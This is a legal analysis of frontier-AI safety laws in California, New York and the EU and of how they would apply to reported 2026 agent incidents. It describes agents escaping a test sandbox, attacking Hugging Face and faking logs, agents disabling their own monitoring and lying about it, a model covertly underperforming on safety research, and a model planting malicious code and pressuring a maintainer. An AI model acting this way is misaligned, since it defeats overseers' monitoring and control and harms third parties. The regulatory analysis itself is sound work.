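The evasion clause overlaps with the crime clause. A model that breaks out of its test environment and attacks a power company unsupervised meets both. But an agent can commit a serious crime without evading anyone's control. If a thief tells an agent to empty thousands of bank accounts and leaves it unsupervised, the agent is still under its user's control, so only the crime clause clearly applies.

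A model can also evade control without committing a listed crime. For example, an agent might bypass a safety lock to finish a production run on time and cause a gas leak that injures 80 people. If a human did this, it might be negligence rather than assault, but the evasion clause covers the leak in either case.

The evasion clause may have become more important as the legislature narrowed the rest of the definition. The July draft covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The final crime clause applies only if there is no *meaningful* human oversight, intervention or supervision. It therefore excludes an AI-assisted attack that criminals direct step by step, even if the attack does $5 billion of damage.

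The state could argue that such an attack falls under the evasion clause if the criminals had tricked the model into dropping its safeguards, because the model would then be acting against its developer's rules. The developer would reply that the criminals, not the model, had evaded its control. The word "meaningful" is also open to argument, for example when a person approves every step an agent proposes without reading any of them.

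### Three cases

In the first case, a model copies itself to a server outside the company, and the copy does nothing. If nobody authorised this, the model has evaded its developer's control on any reading. But the event has caused no casualties or property damage, so it lacks the kind of harm that the definition requires.

Under the statute, evasion must be part of an incident that causes the specified casualties or damage. The Future of Privacy Forum instead lists evasion alongside those thresholds, as if it were a catastrophic risk by itself. A copy of a model that evades control may still pose a catastrophic risk before it causes any harm. If the copy could attack a power grid and nobody can delete it, mass harm may be both foreseeable and material, and the company would have to address that risk under its framework.

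The company itself could also lose a trade secret worth over $1 billion if a rival found the copy and published the weights. Intangible property counts, and neither law requires the property to belong to someone else.

For the second case, imagine an agent that manages refrigerated warehouses. Its user tells it to cut electricity use by 5%, but it turns off the cooling entirely and ruins $2 billion worth of vaccines. The damage is large enough and comes from a single incident. Foreseeability depends on what the developer knew beforehand, and would be hard to deny if similar agents had often gone beyond their instructions in tests.

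Evasion is the difficult element. If the agent had permission to change the temperature but went too far, the case meets the definition only on the broad reading. If the warehouse had locked the temperature settings and the agent found a manager's password to unlock them, the case meets the definition on both readings. The crime clause is less likely to apply because its list of crimes does not include destroying property, although using the password might count as a cyberattack.

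In the third case, a model speeds up a company's AI research, so the company releases a new coding assistant every two weeks instead of twice a year. Its testers can't keep up. Over a year, hundreds of separate faults each cost customers a few million dollars, for a total of $1.5 billion.

This falls outside the definition because there is no single incident, and because the model did the research it was asked to do without evading control, committing a listed crime or helping anyone build a weapon. The July draft's "course of conduct" might have solved the first problem, but not the second. Even a single fault that cost $3 billion would not qualify if no model had done any of the listed things.

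### Exclusions and smaller successors

Apart from lost equity, both laws exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information a model provides that is already public in a similar form. This exclusion matters mainly for weapons. The second is risk from the federal government's lawful activity. If a federal agency lawfully uses a model and the model escapes the agency's control, it is unclear whether the risk comes from the government's activity or from the model. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially. This exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

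New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. In the warehouse case, it could blame the customer for giving the agent too much access. This probably has little effect, because both states penalize developers for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making misleading statements or breaking their own frameworks, not for the harm itself. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, summed up this part of the bill as "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

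Research automation could lead to a catastrophic risk indirectly, if a model helped to build a successor that later evaded control and caused mass harm. The laws would then apply to what the successor did, but only if the incident involved a frontier model. If a frontier model designed and trained a new model from scratch, and the new model was below the computing threshold, it would probably fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

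The original RAISE Act partly covered small successors to frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it from another frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. The amended law dropped this rule. In California, SB 53's whistleblower protections apply the definition of catastrophic risk to all foundation models, regardless of computing power. A safety employee at a frontier developer may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a small successor, even though the company's framework need not cover that model. New York removed its own protections for employees.

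The legislature left self-improvement out of SB 53, even though both committee analyses mention that a sufficiently advanced AI could be tasked with creating its own successor and that progress might then become self-sustaining. The legislature wrote the definition around what a model does in an incident rather than how a company builds its models.

### Who could settle the meaning

New York's new office could use its rule-making power to clarify the terms, but California's agencies have no comparable power. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must each year recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

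Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to its whistleblower rules. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), they wrote that the rules relied on "inherently subjective" terms, including danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, in a field where people disagree about what is risky.

A California court could eventually settle what counts as evading control, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In November 2026 the attorney general sued OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes agents that had "escaped the testing environment" and refers to OpenAI's "loss of control". According to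 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The complaint uses the term broadly, in a sense much closer to the EU Code's definition than to a catastrophe. But its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the court may never have to decide what "evading" means.

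## Which AI agent incidents of 2026 would developers have had to report?

California's law probably did not require developers to report any of the best-documented cases from 2026 in which AI agents misbehaved, although two come close. The EU Code of Practice is stricter, and the most serious of these cases, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fairly clearly falls within it. New York's law does not apply to any of them because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

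### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Both state laws require frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident". In the texts that AGORA and the New York State Senate reproduce, the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury (the weights clause)
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (the catastrophe clause)
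- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control clause)
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring (the deception clause)

The deception clause also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

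The other three clauses all require actual harm, but the amount varies oddly. Under the loss-of-control clause, even one minor injury is enough. If a developer loses control of an agent that operates a warehouse crane and a worker breaks a finger, the developer must report it. If the agent destroys $900 million worth of stock but hurts nobody, the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply, and neither does the catastrophe clause, which covers property damage only above $1 billion.

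California's legislature amended SB 53 late in the process to narrow some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This fits poorly with the legislature's own findings, which describe incident reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A developer that reports only after someone is injured can't give much warning. The deception clause is the only one of the four that can apply before any harm is done.

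Its last condition is also the vaguest, because neither law specifies a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. One possible baseline is the company's own earlier estimate. If a company had assumed that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, and an agent then stops the monitoring from detecting it, the risk is higher than the company thought. But a company that already considered its models very dangerous could reply that it had learned nothing new, so more pessimistic companies would have less to report. A court might avoid this result by comparing the risk with what it would have been if the model had behaved honestly.

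### Serious incidents under the Code

The Code's Commitment 9 requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights by a thief or by the model itself.

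A signatory to the EU Code would have to report a breach of this kind to the AI Office even if it injured no one, for example if a model copied its own weights to an outside server and the copy then did nothing. In California, the developer would have to report the same event only if the model had deceived it and the deception clause's other conditions were met.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory could argue that a breach counts only when it leads to one of the harms in the Act, such as serious damage to property. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Code, which sets a separate reporting deadline for such breaches.

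A report must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. It must also include any patterns connected to the incident that the company has found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. A company does not have to report a near miss on its own, but it needs records of near misses to include them in a later report on a serious incident. According to the European Commission's text, companies have a practical reason to keep records in advance because the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. The text also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

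### How long a developer has

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers it |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the danger |
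| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | Same |

New York's "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. California's law does not specify how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and the first report can be incomplete. The signatory must then update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

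The states' 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority only about something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent escapes and takes over the controls of a chemical plant, where it could kill people within hours. Until someone is hurt, the loss-of-control clause does not apply, so the developer does not have to alert anyone under the 24-hour rule unless the agent also deceived it. Most developers would presumably call the police even if the rule did not require it.

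Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting incident reporting requirements for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No court has interpreted these tests, so how they apply to real events is a matter of analysis. California officials have publicly given a view on only one of the four cases discussed here, the Hugging Face break-in.

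In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

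METR, a non-profit that advises the AI Office, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face believes that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face had publicly said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models or data.

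The incident does not meet the weights clause or the catastrophe clause of California's law, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. For the same reason, it does not meet the loss-of-control clause, although it plainly meets the rest of that clause, since OpenAI could hardly direct or stop agents when it didn't know what they were doing.

The deception clause comes much closer to applying. Faking activity logs is a deceptive technique, and developers rely on such logs to monitor their agents, so the agents probably used a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring. It is less certain that they did so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer,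 and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The exclusion would cover a test of whether a model will falsify its logs, but probably not a hacking test in which the model falsifies them unprompted.

The remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is open to doubt. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company for about two and a half days without their developer noticing. If they had attacked a hospital network instead, people might have died. But the agents were pursuing a test score and did limited damage, so a developer could argue that the break-in demonstrated a risk of further data breaches but not of mass casualties. The case for increased catastrophic risk seems stronger, because the same skills and lack of supervision would be dangerous against almost any target.

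Cal OES, the California emergency services office that receives the reports, disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is true, but it doesn't address the question of deception. Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs. If OpenAI discovered the faked logs only later, the 15-day reporting period would have started then.

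Even the published findings are incomplete. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and its partner Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded.

The case for reporting is clearer under the Code. The break-in was a cyberattack on another company, several hundred agents took part, and the attackers reached customers' data. This was almost certainly a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The main doubt is whether a signatory could rely on the Act's narrower list of harms. The Code also applies to development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI would not be excused merely because it was still testing.

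If OpenAI had learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, it would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office. In California it would have had until 4 August, assuming the deception clause applied. New York's deadline would have been 23 July, had its rules been in force. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

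In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent but had no satisfying explanation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was using these agents internally and that California's attorney general has also taken an interest in them.

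Nobody was hurt and no weights are known to have left the company, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents were doing ordinary work rather than taking a test, which meets the clause's condition about evaluations. Both made monitoring less effective, and so subverted it in the ordinary sense of the word.

The clause applies only if a model uses deception "to subvert" monitoring. An agent that openly changes a monitoring setting because it thinks it has permission has deceived nobody, so the first case does not meet this condition. In the second case the agent lied, but only after the change, so a developer could argue that the monitoring was already weaker by then. That defence would be rather technical, since a false denial can keep the monitoring switched off for longer, which subverts it further.

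Whether the second case demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk depends on facts that are not public: how much of the monitoring the agent weakened, for how long, and what it could have done in the meantime. An agent with access to the company's training cluster could have done far more than one editing a spreadsheet. If the agent had broad access, the second case might qualify more clearly as a critical safety incident than the much more dramatic break-in at Hugging Face.

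The weakened monitor is probably not a serious incident under the Code, because it is not one of the listed harms. A signatory could argue that it was a serious cybersecurity breach because an insider tampered with a security system, since the Code counts models among possible insiders. But "serious" would be hard to justify without any theft, attack or damage. The incident looks more like a near miss, which the company should record and consider in its next risk assessment.

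### Worse work on safety research

The case most closely connected with research automation involved covert underperformance, not a break-in. OpenAI's staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when helping with safety research. To find out whether this was a pattern, the company gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research, and it did not disclose that it was doing less of the safety work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026).

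The three clauses that require harm again do not apply. Astra deceived its developer by inventing an obstacle, which meets part of the deception clause. But that clause covers only deception used to subvert "controls or monitoring", and safety research is usually neither. The clause would probably apply if Astra had been asked to build a new monitor and had quietly made it worse, but probably not if it was studying a general question about how models learn.

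The condition about evaluations excludes the figures of 10% and 16%, because OpenAI designed the matched tasks to bring out exactly this behaviour. It does not exclude what staff saw in their everyday work, so a developer in this position might have to report those observations but not the experiment that confirmed them.

It is again doubtful that the behaviour increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and says that openly refusing many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. A model that works badly because of ethical objections is less alarming than one that tries to avoid control. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a company that relies on models to make later models safe may not notice for some time that their research is worse than it thinks.

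The Code does not treat this as a serious incident either, because none of the harms it lists occurred. The episode is still directly relevant to the signatory's assessment of loss of control, because the Code's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming on tests. A regulator would therefore be more likely to learn of it from the company's safety report than from an incident report.

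### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

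The deception clause covers only deception against the frontier developer, so it does not apply to this case, in which the model deceived the maintainer of a software project. Neither the fake accounts nor the malicious code seem to have been aimed at Anthropic's controls. It therefore does not matter whether the exclusion for evaluations applies, although the institute, like OpenAI, was testing hacking rather than deception of the developer.

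The loss-of-control clause does not apply because nobody was injured. It is also doubtful that the institute had lost control. It had asked the model to hack and could presumably have ended the test, but the model had targeted a stranger's project.

Under the Code, an attempt to add malicious code is a near miss if the maintainer rejected it. If the maintainer had accepted the code and thousands of people had installed it, the incident would have been a serious cybersecurity breach, and Anthropic would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. In California, even that would not have been a critical safety incident unless the code had injured someone or caused a catastrophe.

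### What California has been told

Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the break-in itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

No developer's report of a critical safety incident has become public. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so some may have been filed without the public knowing. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. If California has received only one or two incident reports by the time of its first annual report, the anonymised version may contain very little.

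At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies' models had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She also thought it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A large developer that fails to report a reportable incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum the legislature had reduced from $10 million.

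In November, Ziosi (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California still needs to ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that was vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's proposed test, "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", conduct would not need to have harmed anyone to meet the test. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify. Mythos 5's malicious code might, depending on what it was able to do. Astra's poor safety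 research and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring would not, because no third party was involved.

The proposal would therefore cover attacks on outsiders but not failures inside a company that might make later attacks harder to detect. It may also have had a commercial motive. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The gap in the law exists regardless of motive, so this isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

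### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without relying on the incident rules. His office had opened an investigation into the break-in and served the company a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The suit instead uses two older and much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, traditionally by things like pollution and blocked roads. Neither requires the state to show that an event was a critical safety incident or that anyone was injured. The caption does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice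 is "unlawful".

The California Attorney General mainly claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the AI systems simply went rogue. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Some of these allegations resemble violations that SB 53 penalises, such as making misleading statements or failing to follow a published framework. To win under SB 53, however, the state would have to connect the allegations to catastrophic risk or to a specific commitment in OpenAI's framework.

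The complaint also mentions research automation, citing the industry's pursuit of "recursive self-improvement" as one reason why safeguards and oversight are essential. The alleged violations do not depend on this background.

Another public accusation against OpenAI does rely on SB 53. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that the company had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation concerns what a developer must publish about its models, not what it must report after an incident.

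The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices and pay $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The court order is probably the most important part because it could change how OpenAI tests its models, which a penalty for failing to file a report would not do.

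OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the break-in, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

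The complaint alleges instead that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the others if they injured nobody and no agent deceived the company in the way the deception clause describes.

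## Do the rules reach research automation inside a company before release?

The rules only partly cover research automation inside a company before release. Both state laws require a large frontier developer to plan for the risks of using its own models in-house and to send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house. Signatories to the Code must assess a model while they develop it, but they generally don't have to tell the AI Office how they have used it in research until they release it.

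### Why the months before release matter

AI companies automate research inside their laboratories, often with models that nobody outside can use yet. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, collects examples from the companies' publications. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, and staff used the model more and more widely. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, made training those models more efficient. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best in-house models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

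In two months, a model that speeds up research can help design and train its successor before any customer or outside researcher has had a chance to notice the first model's faults. If a duty begins only at release, the company may already have used the model to build the next one.

### What the state laws count as deployment

Under both state laws, "deploying" a frontier model means making it available to a third party. A company's own staff are not a third party, so a model used only inside the company is not deployed. Large frontier developers must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, so they do not have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

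Giving the model to outsiders doesn't count as deployment either if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate that model. A company can therefore have an outside laboratory test it without publishing anything. Lending the model to a partner that uses it to design a different model probably counts as deployment, because the exception covers only work on the model itself. It is less clear whether another company in the same corporate group is a third party.

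The safety framework reaches further. Three of the ten subjects that it must cover, as AGORA reproduces them, expressly concern models before release:

- how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

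Neither law defines "extensively". The number of employees who use a model is a poor measure for research automation. Ten researchers who have thousands of copies running experiments around the clock are probably using the model extensively, while the same ten would not be if they each asked it a few questions a day.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company's upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra until it could put stronger security in place. The state laws don't require such a pause, but they do require the company to describe how it makes the decision and to act as described.

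California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter for companies that write little about internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May to meet both California's law and the EU Code, applies the company's risk processes to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It does not specify which cases.

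This seems narrower than the statute, which gives circumvention as only one example of a risk from internal use. Suppose researchers ask an unreleased model to attack a test network and, because of a setup mistake, it attacks a real hospital. The model has not necessarily circumvented any oversight, but the risk still comes from internal use. OpenAI may deal with such cases under its separate Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. But OpenAI has named the governance framework as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, so the state can most easily enforce that one.

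New York also has a duty that applies from the development stage. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. The company does not have to describe what its models do unless the regulator asks for more information.

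### Confidential summaries

A large frontier developer must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house, by default every three months. In California, a company can set another "reasonable" schedule by informing Cal OES in writing. It could therefore switch to reporting once a year without prior approval, though someone might object. In New York, a company must request a different schedule, and the regulator can refuse.

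A late change to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee still considered summaries of these assessments particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release and transparency reports cover only released models. It quoted the governor's expert working group, which observed that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

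Both states exempt the internal-use summaries from public records law and restrict which officials may read them. California's law expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. If a summary shows that a company is ignoring its own framework, New York's officials have a clear way to act on it, while California's might first need legal advice.

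### Whether "any assessment" requires one

The phrase "any assessment" could mean every assessment the law expects a company to make, or only those it happens to make. On the second reading, a company that never assesses its internal use has nothing to summarise.

Some evidence supports this reading. The committee explained that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a company may say it does not. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, described the duty as disclosing summaries of "any assessments", which does not resolve the ambiguity.

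But the rest of the statute suggests that developers must assess the risk from internal use. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing" that risk, which implies that the developer does assess it. The three-month schedule would also be strange if developers might never have anything to send. And if a company commits to an assessment in its framework, it must carry it out, because both laws penalise developers that break their own frameworks.

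The duty to assess probably comes from the framework rather than from the rule on summaries, which makes it real but flexible. A company could write in its framework that it assesses internal use only after a model reaches a certain capability level, and it would then not have to provide a summary for models below that level. It would be harder to write that it makes no assessments at all, especially in New York, since that hardly describes "in detail" how the company handles the risk.

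Neither law lists what an internal-use summary must contain, although a large developer's transparency report must include the results of its assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company might therefore send one paragraph stating that it had examined the risk and found it acceptable, provided this was not materially misleading. The summary also needs to cover only catastrophic risk. If a model does half of a company's research and the company sees no foreseeable way for this to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars' worth of damage, the summary need not mention research automation.

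### The dispute over the AI Act

An AI system is a model together with the software and tools that let it act. The AI Act applies to a provider that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. But for general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

The first argument against covering in-house models is that legislators could have written "putting into service" for models too if they had wanted the Act to apply whenever a company started using its own model. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Recital 97, the duties apply once a model is on the market. And in ordinary language, a company that gives a model to its own engineers hasn't put it on any market.

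Those who favour coverage can reply that the Act's definition is wider than the ordinary meaning. It includes supplying a model for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a company that uses a model to build its products is arguably doing that. The Commission partly agrees. According to the law firm Freshfields, one example in the Commission's guidelines is a model that a company uses for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

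Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. A model can't do much research without access to code, data and computers, so in practice a company builds it into an agent. The agent is an AI system, and the company puts it into service for its own use by letting staff use it. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

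But a company could argue that recital 97 can't bring in a model that the Act's main text leaves out, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles. Under an exemption in the same recital, the duties should also "in any case not apply" to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

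Much therefore depends on whether AI research is "essential" to an AI company's products. The company could argue that its customers are paying for the current model, which works without the next one, and that people could do the research themselves, though more slowly. A regulator could reply that a company can't stay in this business without developing new models, and that a model that writes most of the training code is part of how the product gets made. The regulator's argument becomes stronger as the model does more of the work. It would be weak for a model that only summarises research papers, but quite strong for one that runs most of the experiments behind a commercial release.

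The Act has two further exemptions for research. One covers models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" excludes a model that the company also plans to sell. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and includes scaling up production in product-oriented research. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented.

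Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It protects building a model, not using a finished one. If a model designs experiments for its successor, the company is still developing the successor but is already using the first model.

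Leaving out in-house general-purpose models would also be odd, because the Act would still apply to a company's weaker, more specialised in-house systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, but not to its most capable ones.

The argument from recital 97 also depends on location. "Putting into service" refers to use "in the Union", so the argument is stronger for a company with engineers in Paris than for one whose staff all work in San Francisco. The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, so sending research results to a Paris office might be enough. However, this rule, too, mentions systems and not models.

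Pistillo still regards the question as open. The case for coverage seems good when staff in the EU use the model, as part of an agent, to build commercial products, but poor when the model never leaves California.

### What signatories disclose about research use

The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. If a signatory plans to release a model, it commits under the Code to assessing the risks throughout development. It must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more people get access. It should continue to develop or use the model only if it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office learns the details from the Model Report, which is due when the model goes on the market.

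Measure 7.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, deals most directly with research automation. The signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Because this includes past use, research the model did before its release belongs in the report. The signatory must also describe the versions it uses itself and how their safeguards and risks differ. The report would have to describe a version with its cyber filters switched off, even if only employees could use it.

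Under Measure 7.3, the signatory outlines how it intends to improve the model in the following six months, including any work it plans to give to other AI models. It also describes how future models' capabilities and tendencies may differ, and any new safeguards it intends to add. The AI Office accepts that such plans can change.

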